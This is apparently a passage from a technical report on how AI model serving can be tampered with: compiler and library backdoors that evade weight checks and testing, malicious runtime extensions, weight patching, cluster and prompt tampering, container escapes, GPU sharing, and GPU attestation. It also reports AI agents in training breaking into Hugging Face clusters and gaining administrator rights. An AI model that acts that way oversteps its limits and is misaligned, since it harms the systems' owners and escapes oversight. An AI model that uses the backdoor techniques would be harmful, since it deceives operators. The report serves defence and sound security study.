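Intruders may also be able to attack the host from the GPU without Rowhammer. Recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers can let GPU code access host memory directly, so that programmers don't have to copy data back and forth. *GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues) describes an attack that exploits this feature to target host memory from the GPU.

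### How a routine gets onto the GPU

Programmers call a routine that runs on the GPU a "kernel", but it has nothing to do with the operating system's kernel. Such a routine passes through several stages before it runs, and an attacker could replace it at each one:

1. When the serving program starts, the operating system searches a list of folders for the libraries it needs, such as cuBLAS. A false library could take the real one's place if it comes first in the search, or if a setting tells the system to load it first.
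2. A library usually contains machine code for particular GPU generations. It may also contain PTX, an intermediate language that stays stable across generations. If the machine code for a GPU is missing, the driver compiles it from the PTX, so an altered compiler could add something at this point.
3. Many serving programs also compile parts of the model themselves, often merging several operations into one faster routine. This brings in a second compiler.
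4. The driver and the serving program can save compiled routines in a cache on disk to avoid repeating the work. An intruder who can write to the cache could swap a routine and wait for the next restart.
5. The driver copies the machine code into GPU memory, where an altered driver could change it.

Gu and colleagues used the first of these openings for research. Because the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver are closed source, they loaded modified libraries ahead of the originals to observe what the software did. They only observed, but a library loaded this way could also change the data it handles. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in the random-number generator that image-generating models rely on. Inspecting the model's weights is unlikely to reveal this backdoor.

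### A multiplication that is almost always right

An attacker who replaces the whole cuBLAS library can be more selective than GPUBreach, which ruined nearly every answer. Let X be a matrix with one row for each token of the prompt, and W a layer's weights. The genuine routine returns

Y = XW

The altered routine first looks for a secret pattern in X. If the pattern is absent, it returns XW, exactly as before. If the pattern is present, it returns

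Y = XW′

where W′ differs from W in a few places. The library would not need to store a second model. PrisonBreak removed most refusals with 5 to 25 bit flips, so a short list of changes might be enough.

Suppose the pattern appears by chance in one prompt in a billion. With p as that probability and n as the number of test prompts, the chance that a test triggers the change at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

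A test of 10,000 questions would have about a 0.001% chance of triggering the change. If p is the chance that a single prompt triggers it, the operator would need about 3/p prompts, or three billion, for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. On prompts that don't trigger it, the altered server gives the same answers as a clean one, so its accuracy is also the same. Checking the routine against correct results for random matrices would miss the change because those matrices are also unlikely to trigger it. Checking the weights in memory would not reveal it either, because they would be correct.

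### Compilers that add a backdoor

In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models, so that it added a small pattern detector to each model it compiled. When the detector found the pattern, the program replaced the model's output with one the attacker had chosen. This worked on every input with the pattern and did not reduce accuracy on other inputs.

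For images, the pattern was a patch of 10 × 10 pixels with tiny colour changes. Each pixel has three colour values, which makes 300 yes-or-no choices and far too many combinations for a defender to try. For text, the pattern was the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". The right spacing made a classifier label a message about blowing up buses as harmless. This spacing pattern did not occur in Wikipedia.

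The text pattern is less secure than the image one. Clifford and colleagues assume up to nine possible gaps for each "and", which gives 9^7, or about 4.8 million, combinations. A defender who knew the scheme could try them all on a small classifier. Finding the backdoor by inspecting the compiled program is harder. When the team translated one compiled model back into readable code, the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function that already had 12,000.

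The team's best proposed defence runs each input twice, once with a little random noise added, and compares the results. The noise would destroy this image pattern. But the check doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a pattern that survives noise.

A genuine compiler can also activate a backdoor if the model's provider has designed the model for this. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack, which exploits rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and compilers reorder calculations to make them faster. In the team's tests on ordinary models, the reordering changed the outputs by less than a millionth and never changed the chosen category.

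Chen and colleagues trained models to magnify that difference. Many models contain units that output zero unless their input exceeds a threshold. The team set thresholds so that the trigger produced a value just below the threshold before compilation and just above it afterwards. They trained the later layers to output the attacker's chosen category when they received the resulting signal. The trigger worked no more often than guessing before compilation, but it worked on 96.6% to 100% of images afterwards, across six models and three compilers. It also worked about 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models used as classifiers.

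The attacker here supplies the model file, so checking it against the publisher's hash does not help. The attack still shows that testing a model before it is compiled can miss a backdoor, because four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. The team also made a trigger that worked with one compiler on a GPU (99.8%) but did no better than guessing with five other settings.

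Chen and colleagues also report "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. They searched for inputs on which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a rounding difference could reverse their order. This shows that compilation can change an answer, but not that ordinary users would often encounter such inputs.

Moving a model to a different GPU can also change its numerical results, because libraries choose different routines for different chips. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) calculated a sum whose exact value is 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. The team then altered image classifiers so that a chosen image received different labels on two types of GPU. This succeeded in more than 94% of attempts for almost every pair of GPUs, and the altered models typically kept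 99.8% of their original performance. The method works only for images chosen in advance, and it became unreliable with more than four images. An operator who tests a model on one type of GPU and runs it on another could still miss the change.

### Extensions that watch a model run

Programs that run models accept extensions from other developers, so an attacker may not need to alter the compiler. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) wrote malicious extensions for two such programs, ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. A victim might install an extension because it promises to make a model faster. The extension runs with an ordinary user's privileges.

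In the version that attacks a trained image classifier, a small detector checks each input for the trigger. If the trigger is present, the extension raises the score of the attacker's chosen category after the model has calculated its output. The attack does not change the weights, so a scan of the model file finds nothing wrong. Five malware-analysis tools also failed to flag the extensions, but Rahaman and colleagues explain that the public detection rules do not cover this kind of malware. Vendors could add rules for known examples.

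Another version changes the weights. If the extension was also present during training, it can save a short list of the weights that matter most. Later it flips bits in those weights directly in memory, without Rowhammer. Flipping 25 bits in ResNet-50, an image classifier, took about a millisecond and cut its accuracy from 89% to 0.5%. Flipping six bits in a LLaMA language model with almost 13 billion weights cut its accuracy on a test with two possible answers from 95.2% to 38.4%, which is worse than guessing.

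### Patching weights while a model runs

For *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Costales, Mao and colleagues wrote software that found a running model's weights in the host's main memory and overwrote some of them. The attack needed administrator rights and a copy of the weights. It did not depend on a flaw, because the operating system lets administrators read and write other programs' memory.

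Choosing a small change was harder, because sending a whole new model to the server might attract attention. The team retrained the model to respond to a trigger but allowed only a few weights in each layer to change, mostly those with the largest gradients. In an image classifier with 45.9 million weights, they changed 1,000, or about 0.002%. The altered model classified 92.8% of images with the trigger as "dog". Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.0% to 92.2%, which an operator might notice.

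Changing about 100 of the 2.1 million parameters in a model that steers a car made it turn right on 99.7% of images with the trigger, and its ordinary steering did not get worse. The attack also worked well on three of the four models tested with only 1% of the training data.

The models were small and held in main memory, but an intruder with the same rights could reach weights on the GPU through the driver. The experiment is still useful evidence because it tested the whole attack on running programs, six years before Eclypsium's demonstration.

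### Attacks that begin with a request

Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, studied an attacker with much less access, who can only send requests to a model. They looked at buffer overflows in programs that run on the GPU. GPUBreach exploited the same type of bug in the driver. A CPU normally won't run code from memory that a program can write to, but Guo and colleagues found no such protection on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested, from the Volta to the Ada Lovelace generation. An overflow could therefore let an attacker run their own code on the GPU.

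The attack overwrote weights in the first layer of four image classifiers. Setting 10% of that layer's weights to a large value cut one model's accuracy from 93.6% to 0.1% and another's from 85.0% to 58.2%. The changed weights stayed in memory, so they also affected later users' requests. A variant that reused code already on the GPU could not control the values it wrote, and usually had little effect when it changed only 10% of the weights.

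But the team planted the overflow bug themselves because they found none in the frameworks they used. The experiment shows what such a bug would allow, not that a remote user can do this to a real service. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) describes a tool that searches machine-learning frameworks for memory errors of this kind, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Operators can also look for these errors as they occur. The detector in *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) slowed 44 test programs, including two Llama models, by 13% on average, which is a substantial slowdown for a company with thousands of GPUs.

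Serving programs and drivers have also had security flaws. NVIDIA's advisories often list "data tampering" as a possible consequence, but this is a general category and does not mean that anyone has altered a model.

| Flaw | Consequences that NVIDIA's advisory lists | What researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23319, in the Triton Inference Server, a program for serving models | Remote code execution, data tampering, data disclosure, denial of service | The security company Wiz described how an outsider without a login could combine it with two other flaws to take over the server |
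| CVE-2025-23280, in the Linux GPU driver | Code execution, greater privileges, data tampering, data disclosure, denial of service | The security company Quarkslab used it to read and write kernel memory from an ordinary program |

NVIDIA fixed both flaws in 2025. Wiz said the Triton flaws could lead to manipulated responses, and an intruder with either kind of access could probably change a model. Neither company published a test of an altered model.

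### What signatures and rebuilds leave open

Operators have several ways to keep altered software off a server:

| Defence | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signed kernel modules | Whether a trusted key signed a driver, before the kernel loads it | Flaws in a signed driver; altered CUDA libraries |
| Read-only system image | Whether each part of the image matches a known hash when the server reads it | Changes in memory; files outside the image, such as containers and cached routines |
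| Measured system image | Which software the server loaded, recorded as hashes in a security chip | Changes after loading; software that nobody measured |
| Package signatures | Who released a package | A malicious publisher, or an intruder in the publisher's systems |
| Reproducible builds | Whether the published source code produces the released program | Malicious source code; closed-source libraries |

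Signed modules give less protection if an intruder can get the signing key. Some operators compile NVIDIA's driver on each server to match its version of Linux, and sign it with a key kept on the same machine. An intruder with administrator rights may then be able to sign an altered driver. Keeping the key on a separate build machine prevents this.

Reproducible builds can expose a change that an intruder makes in one company's build system, because independent people can compile the same source code and check that they get identical files. But outsiders cannot rebuild cuBLAS or the user-mode driver, because NVIDIA does not publish their source code. Rahaman and colleagues say that the method does not yet extend to models compiled for a particular server. The compiled model depends on the GPU, the software versions and the optimisation settings, and no public register lists the correct results.

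The compiler that performs the rebuild could also be malicious, a problem Ken Thompson showed for ordinary software in 1984. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites diverse double-compiling, a partial answer that David Wheeler published in 2005. A defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler. A match is good evidence that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, but the method would not expose a backdoor like ImpNet's if someone had put it in the source. Clifford and colleagues think that only a line-by-line reading would find it there, and that few teams still do this.

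Operators can reduce the risk from cached routines by compiling the model once on a separate build machine, signing the result and putting it in the read-only image. The server then does not need to load new routines from a writable folder.

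## Containers, virtual machines and cluster schedulers

The cluster software decides which model a server runs, so customers can get the wrong model even if the operator has signed every library and driver on the server. Whoever controls that software can swap the model, rewrite its instructions or send one customer to an altered copy. These are ordinary configuration changes that don't require access to GPU memory.

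### How a cluster chooses what to run

In Kubernetes, an operator describes each workload in a text file called a manifest. For a language model, it names the container image, the number of GPUs, the location of the weights and the serving program's settings. The cluster then works through these steps:

1. The API server, which receives all changes to the cluster, checks that the sender has permission and records the manifest in a database.
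2. The scheduler picks a machine with enough free GPUs and the right labels, which are short tags that describe each machine.
3. An agent on that machine, the kubelet, downloads the image from a registry and starts the container.
4. The serving program loads the weights from the location in its settings.
5. A gateway receives each customer's request, checks the customer's key and forwards the request to a running copy of the model.

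| Choice | Who can usually change it | What a harmful change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Anyone who can edit the manifest or publish to the registry | Run altered serving code |
| Weights | Anyone who can edit the manifest or write to the model store | Serve an older, weaker or retrained model |
| System prompt and sampling settings | Application developers, and anyone who can edit the configuration | Add hidden instructions, or favour certain words |
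| Filters | Whoever configures the gateway or the filtering service | Let harmful requests and replies through |
| Machine | Cluster administrator | Move the model to a server that the attacker controls |
| Route for each customer | Gateway administrator | Send one customer to an altered copy |

Some of these changes don't show up in the manifest. A manifest often identifies an image by a tag such as "latest", which the publisher can later attach to a different image. The server may then run new code after a restart. Identifying the image by its hash prevents this.

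### Changing the answers through configuration

The system prompt is text that the operator puts before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. Editing it requires no knowledge of the model's weights. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic.

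Sampling settings control how the serving program picks each token. The model gives every token i a score z_i, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 3. At T = 1, the model picks the less likely one about 5% of the time. At T = 2, it does so about 18% of the time.

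Many serving programs can also add a fixed number b to one token's score. At T = 1, this multiplies the token's odds by e^b. With b = 5, a probability of 1% would rise to about 60%. BitHydra had to flip bits in the weights to make the end token less likely, but someone who controls the settings could subtract a number from its score instead. This method is crude because it changes the token's score in every context.

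Many services also run separate filters that block harmful requests or replies. Removing a filter does not change the model's answers to ordinary questions, so an accuracy test would not reveal the removal, but a test with harmful requests probably would.

Selective routing is harder to find. The gateway can route requests by customer, sending one customer's to an altered copy of the model and everyone else's to the clean one. If the operator tests only from its own account, none of its tests will reach the altered copy. The customer could compare replies with someone who has another account, but random sampling makes replies differ anyway. Anthropic's accidental routing error in 2025 shows that requests can go to the wrong servers for weeks before the operator finds the cause.

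To catch these problems, the operator has to compare the running configuration with the approved one as well as check hashes, because an old version of a model has a valid hash too. Configuration changes tend to leave more evidence than edits to memory, because Kubernetes can log each request to its API server. An intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete those logs unless the cluster immediately copies them to a separate system.

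### Why GPU containers need help from the host

A container can normally access only its own files and a few harmless devices. To use a GPU, it also needs the GPU's device files and user-mode driver libraries that match the host's kernel-mode driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs on the host with administrator rights, adds both while the container is starting.

Wiz explains that the toolkit handles the container's files before the usual security restrictions apply. A customer or an outside publisher may have supplied those files, so a mistake in the toolkit can give that customer or publisher control of the host.

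Wiz found two such mistakes. In CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked a file location inside the container, but a malicious image could change where that location led before the toolkit used it. This gave the container access to all the host's files, which an attacker could use to take over the host. In CVE-2025-23266, a privileged helper program on the host accepted settings from the container image, and one of those settings could make it load the attacker's code.

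| Flaw | Possible reach, by Wiz's estimate | Fixed toolkit version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | More than 35% of cloud environments | 1.16.2 in September 2024, but the fix was incomplete; 1.17.4 completed it |
| CVE-2025-23266 | About 37% of cloud environments | 1.17.8 in July 2025 |

SC Media reported that the second estimate came from an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. Both figures describe where the vulnerable software might be running, not how many attackers used it. But Wiz found cloud providers where CVE-2024-0132 was exploitable, and at some of them an attacker could fully compromise a Kubernetes cluster that several customers shared. The vulnerability also affected gVisor, a Google product that isolates containers more strongly, although the last step of the attack did not work unchanged on some systems.

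Some companies still had the newer flaw, CVE-2025-23266, roughly nine to twelve months after NVIDIA fixed it. Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 25 companies that rent out GPUs. At several of them, its team used the flaw to escape from a container and gain administrator rights on the machine beneath it (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). That machine was a virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, and the team did not try to break out of it. Wiz recommends this kind of second barrier because it does not consider containers alone strong enough to separate customers.

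At another provider, customers shared the software that controls the cluster, and some of it was more than two years out of date. The network rules did not properly block traffic between customers, and anyone on the internet could reach the kubelets. In an afternoon, Nanos and colleagues built an attack that used these weaknesses to run code in a second customer account, which they also owned. The provider eventually fixed the problem.

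One of the provider's customers sold access to open models. Nanos and colleagues warn that an attacker on such infrastructure might be able to rewrite the models' replies to include a malicious command, which a coding agent could then run on a developer's computer. They did not test this, but an attacker who controls the serving program would only have to change text.

### Sharing one GPU

A Kubernetes workload that requests one GPU normally gets the whole GPU, but according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, the cluster's administrator can make each GPU appear as several. By default, the shared GPUs keep the same resource name, and only a label on the machine changes. A customer whose manifest does not check that label could end up on a shared GPU without having changed anything.

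There are several ways to share:

| Arrangement | How customers use the GPU | What separates them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | In turns | Page tables | No reserved memory, and weak protection from each other's faults |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS) | At the same time | Page tables | One program's fatal error affects the others |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | At the same time, in up to seven parts | Separate compute units and memory paths | Containers still share the host's driver |
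| Virtual GPU | Usually in turns, from separate virtual machines | Page tables, the IOMMU and separate guest drivers | Flaws in the manager on the host |
| Whole GPU | One customer only | Nobody else's programs run on it | The host, and anything a previous customer left behind |

With time-sharing at its default setting, each program runs for about 2 milliseconds at a time, as measured in *Berth* (2026). Sources disagree about how well this separates customers. NVIDIA says there is no memory or fault isolation, while Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* lists both address-space and error isolation. They are probably using the terms differently, which would explain part of the disagreement. Each program has its own page tables, so it should not be able to read another's data, but nothing limits how much memory it takes. The GPUBreach attack bypassed the page-table protection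 on a time-shared card with ECC off.

MPS is better suited to cooperating programs than to programs from rival customers. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* says that a fatal GPU error in one program reaches every program on that GPU. MPS normally accepts programs from only one user at a time, and a mode that accepts several users does not isolate them from each other. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) calls MPS unsuitable for sharing between users because it does not stop one program's errors from affecting others.

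MIG provides more isolation, because each part has its own section of the cache and its own memory controllers, but it still does not hide everything. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studied NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU, and found that MIG customers share the counters that determine when data moves between CPU and GPU memory. By measuring delays, a program could identify a neighbour's language model with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the prompt's length to within about five tokens on average. Two cooperating programs could also pass each other about 8,500 bits per second. The attack leaks information but does not change any outputs. NVIDIA told the team that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse.

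Virtual GPUs give each customer a virtual machine with its own kernel and driver. Manager software on the host divides the physical GPU among them, so a flaw in that software can undo the separation between customers. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes such a flaw, which might allow code execution and data tampering. No public test shows anyone using it to alter a model.

Giving each customer a whole GPU inside their own virtual machine avoids most of these problems, but it costs more when the customer can't keep the GPU busy. Assigning a whole GPU to a container is less safe because the container still shares the host's kernel with other containers.

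### Handing a server to the next customer

Some customers rent a whole server without a virtual machine, which is called bare metal. They may be able to leave altered software on the BMC or the DPU, and reinstalling the host would not remove it. NVIDIA's default DPU mode trusts the host's administrator, who here is the customer. Nanos and colleagues checked a handful of providers and found at least one server where a customer could reach the DPU's processors from the host.

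A careful handover would include these steps, in this order:

1. Disconnect the server from other customers' networks, and replace every password and key that the previous customer could have learned.
2. Rewrite the firmware of the host, the BMC (by a route it does not control) and the DPU from known copies, and reinstall the DPU's operating system.
3. Switch the power off completely, which clears GPU memory and any GSP firmware loaded there. Check the firmware stored on the GPU board separately.
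4. Erase the disks and install a fresh operating system.
5. Check firmware versions, secure boot, the IOMMU, ECC and the DPU's mode against the expected values.

The order matters because a compromised DPU could alter the new operating system as it arrives over the network. The last step matters because a previous customer may have switched off a protection such as ECC, and that setting can survive a restart.

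The provider also has to check the network that links the servers. On one cluster, Nanos and colleagues could see 532 names of machines and other endpoints, some belonging to other customers, because the provider had left a default network partition active. On another cluster, a single key held by the provider gave administrator access to every server, so anyone who stole it could get into even a clean server.

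### What the exposed monitoring services revealed

Operators monitor GPUs with programs such as NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, which publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors. Between March and May 2026, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that let anyone on the internet see these readings without a login, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. The readings covered more than 12,000 GPUs at nearly 300 organisations.

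About a quarter of the servers also exposed diagnostic functions meant for developers. An attacker could send many requests to these functions at once to use up the program's memory and crash it (CVE-2026-47483). The extra load could also slow down a model on the same server. NVIDIA published a security bulletin about the flaw in July 2026, and version 4.8.2 fixes it.

The flaw lets an attacker obtain information and disrupt service, but not control a model's outputs. Its effect on integrity is "none" in the official score, listed in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026). The flaw could still help with another attack, because the readings show which GPUs a server has and how busy they are, and crashing the program would hide the memory errors that can reveal Rowhammer.

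Lava also found 12,096 servers running a related program, Node Exporter, that exposed details of their network cards. Some revealed exact software and firmware versions, which an attacker could compare with lists of known flaws.

### Which administrator can still get around each control

Signed images let a cluster refuse software that the operator's build system did not approve. The signature covers only what is in the image, so the operator has to sign the weights, system prompt and settings separately if they are stored elsewhere. The build administrator can defeat this control by signing an altered image.

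The API server uses admission rules to reject certain workloads, such as those with unsigned images or access to the host's files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face and gained administrator rights on several of its clusters. Nanos and colleagues note that those clusters had no admission rule to reject containers with special privileges. Such a rule might have slowed the agents. But a cluster administrator can change the rules or add an exception, and the administrator of a single server can start a container on it without going through the API server.

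Separation of duties means one person proposes a change and another must approve it. It would make an edit like the one to Grok's prompt harder, provided the system enforces the rule and nobody can edit the live configuration directly. An administrator who manages staff accounts could still get around it by creating a second account or taking over a colleague's.

An operator can also keep the weights encrypted and have a separate service release the decryption key only to workloads whose attestation reports match an approved list. If a cluster administrator swaps in an altered serving program, it doesn't receive the key and can't read the weights. The key service's administrator can defeat this by adding the altered program to the list.

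Even without the key, the gateway's administrator can send a customer's requests to a different model whose weights are not encrypted, or edit the prompt before it reaches the approved workload. To prevent this, the customer's software has to check which workload it is communicating with and encrypt the request so that only that workload can decrypt it.

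## How GPU attestation works

Attestation lets a customer's software check which workload it is communicating with. The server's chips sign reports that identify the chips and what they have loaded. In an NVIDIA server, the CPU reports on a protected virtual machine and each GPU reports on its own firmware and settings. If the reports pass, the customer can release the key to an encrypted model or send a private prompt. The same hardware is designed to keep the host's administrator from reading or changing the model while it runs. This protection usually slows a model by a few per cent on well-configured Blackwell servers.

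### Why the GPU needs a protected CPU

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) can read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory. Confidential virtual machines remove this access. The CPU creates a temporary key for each one and never gives it to the host. An engine in the memory controller uses the key to encrypt data on its way to main memory and decrypt it on the way back. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

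Devices cannot read the private memory either. They can access only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared, even if the IOMMU would allow more. A compromised DPU should therefore be unable to change weights in private memory. Eclypsium's attack needed that kind of access.

GPU confidential computing, which NVIDIA introduced with Hopper, extends this protection to the GPU. The GPU can't provide it alone, because a host that controlled main memory could alter the weights there before they reached the GPU, and a genuine GPU with a valid report would run the altered model. Intel (2026) therefore describes attesting only the GPU as an incomplete solution.

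### Which attacks the design covers

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, set out the official threat model. It covers five kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Software attack | A host administrator tries to read the weights in GPU memory |
| Basic physical attack | A technician attaches a recorder to the link between CPU and GPU |
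| Software rollback | The host installs an older firmware version with a known flaw |
| Cryptographic attack | An attacker collects encrypted traffic and tries to work out the key |
| Data rollback or replay | The host sends an old message again |

The threat model excludes denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks. In protected mode, the GPU gives the BMC only anonymous readings about the card's health, to limit what an intruder can do through the BMC. The GPU also disables its debugging port.

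The customer still has to trust NVIDIA and the CPU maker, because their chips and firmware enforce the protection and sign the reports. The design therefore protects mainly against intruders and administrators on the host, and much less against a malicious chip supplier.

### The GPU's keys and certificates

Attestation depends on a private key that never leaves the GPU. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key.

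The GPU signs its reports with a second key, called the attestation key. It calculates this key at each full reset by combining the fused secret with measurements of its firmware:

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

The function f gives the same key for the same inputs, but an unrelated key if the firmware is different. Altered firmware should therefore be unable to sign reports with the genuine firmware's key.

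A verifier, the program that checks the report, also needs evidence that the attestation key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. Certificates provide this. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five on the H100, which works as follows:

1. NVIDIA's root key signs its own certificate and the certificate for the GPU model.
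2. The model key signs the certificate for the provisioner, the NVIDIA authority that registers individual GPUs.
3. The provisioner's key signs the certificate for this particular GPU.
4. The GPU's fused key signs the certificate for its attestation key.

The GPU supplies the last two certificates, and the driver supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate.

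### From challenge to decision

The verifier and the GPU then go through these steps, though tools differ in the order of some checks:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a new random number of at least 128 bits.
2. The GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce, 64 measurement records, and the versions of its firmware and driver. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
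3. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce. A report that an attacker had saved earlier would contain a different nonce.
4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether the company has withdrawn any of the certificates, for example because someone stole a key.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for the reported versions. There is one set for the driver and one for the video BIOS, and NVIDIA signs both.
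6. It compares the records with the values that NVIDIA allows.

Suppose the GPU returns a correctly signed report with the right nonce. Two of its records might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Record | What it measures | Reported hash | Allowed hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | A piece of firmware | 7c1e…a4 | 7c1e…a4 | Match |
| 23 | A security setting | 03bf…91 | e85a…2d | Mismatch |

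The verifier rejects this GPU, even if every other record is correct. The signature is still valid because it shows only that the GPU produced the report. The verifier can't tell from the hashes whether an attacker changed the setting or the operator made a mistake.

The verifier can run inside the confidential virtual machine or as a remote service. NVIDIA's remote service stores each nonce for 24 hours and is designed to reject a second request with the same nonce for the same GPU. Intel's service can run a local verifier, but this still gets its reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA. A site with no internet connection can keep its own copies of this data, at the risk of missing a recent revocation. In all these arrangements, NVIDIA makes the GPU and decides which measurements count as correct.

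A failed check does not always stop the GPU from working. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), the driver in full protected mode blocks work until the GPU is marked as ready. The attestation software normally does this after a successful check, but a user inside the virtual machine can also do it by hand. A running model therefore does not show that anyone attested the GPU, so customers who use someone else's service should check the evidence themselves. In a mode for developers, the GPU is marked as ready from the start, but attestation detects that mode and fails.

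### Encrypted traffic and closed registers

The driver and the GPU agree on encryption keys while the driver is loading, using a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its simplest form, both sides know a large prime number p and another number g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing g^a by p). The GPU picks a secret b and sends g^b mod p. Both can then calculate the same value:

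K = (g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p

The host can see both messages but cannot practically work out K from them. The driver also checks the GPU's identity, which stops the host from posing as the GPU and agreeing on a key with the driver. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys that the H100 and the driver derive from the shared secret. Six protect communication with the GSP, six protect it with the SEC2 security processor, and 32 are for the copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU.

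These keys protect the weights on their way to the GPU:

1. The serving program puts a block of weights in the virtual machine's private memory.
2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the block and calculates an authentication tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every bit of the block.
3. The software puts the encrypted block and the tag in a bounce buffer, an area of main memory that the GPU can also reach.
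4. A copy engine fetches the block and calculates the tag again. If the two tags match, it places the decrypted block in protected GPU memory.

Replies travel back the same way. The host can read the bounce buffer, but the data in it is encrypted. If the host flips a single bit, the tags no longer match and the transfer fails. Both sides also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so an old message fails if the host sends it again. Some of the control information around these messages is not encrypted.

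The compute units can only use the weights unencrypted, so the GPU protects the weights inside it by blocking access. A firewall stops the host from accessing the protected memory and most control registers. Once a compute unit has accessed protected memory, it can't use any memory outside it. The copy engines encrypt anything they move out of protected memory.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on the registers of an H100. They read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte register window from the host, four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

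| What the read returned | Normal mode | Protected mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. This is good evidence that the firewall hides almost everything the host could previously read. But the test did not try to write to the registers, so it does not show whether the host could change any of the 1,042 fields. Some of them are probably harmless, because an operator needs basic information to manage the card. NVIDIA has not published what these fields do, and Gu and colleagues asked the company to explain why they need to stay open.

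### Linking the CPU, the GPU and the model

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report could come from two different machines. The software inside the confidential virtual machine links the two reports. The CPU measures this software as the virtual machine starts and includes the result in its signed report. The driver in that virtual machine has an encrypted session with a particular GPU and collects that GPU's report. If the customer recognises the measured software and trusts it to check the GPU, they have evidence about the GPU that the virtual machine is using.

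The CPU's report also has a 64-byte field that the software can fill with a hash of the customer's nonce, the GPU reports and a newly created public key. The CPU's signature then covers all three. The customer can encrypt a prompt with that public key, and only the attested virtual machine can decrypt it.

Intel offers a service that checks the CPU evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and returns one signed token covering up to eight GPUs. The token contains an overall pass or fail for the GPUs and details of each one, such as its firmware version, whether the nonce matched and whether debugging was off. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel does not issue a token, so an outage at NVIDIA could stop new servers from starting. The local verifier reduces this dependence.

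The GPU's records cover its firmware and configuration, not the model's weights. If the model's owner encrypts the weights and leaves the key with a key service, the chain can extend to the weights like this:

1. The CPU measures the start of the virtual machine. The measured software then checks the rest of the system image, which contains the driver, the serving program and the expected hash of the weights.
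2. The serving program creates a key pair and sends the CPU and GPU reports to the key service.
3. If the reports match the owner's approved list, the service encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can use it.
4. The serving program decrypts the weights, calculates their hash and loads them onto the GPU only if the hash is correct.

The hash in step 4 is useful even though the weights are encrypted. Without it, the host could supply an older version of the model that the owner had encrypted with the same key.

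The customer's evidence about the weights is indirect here, because it depends on the measured program doing the check properly. Intel's TDX also lets software add a hash to a running record, which appears in later CPU reports. If R is the current record, h is the hash of the weights and H is the hash function, the new record is

R′ = H(R, h)

Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a value of its choice. A customer who knows the expected sequence of hashes can calculate the final value and compare it with the recorded one. The model's publisher has to tell customers which hash to expect.

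NVIDIA supports the main parts of this design. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that an owner can release a model's decryption key once the confidential virtual machine passes attestation. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe Confidential Containers, a tested design for running such workloads on Kubernetes.

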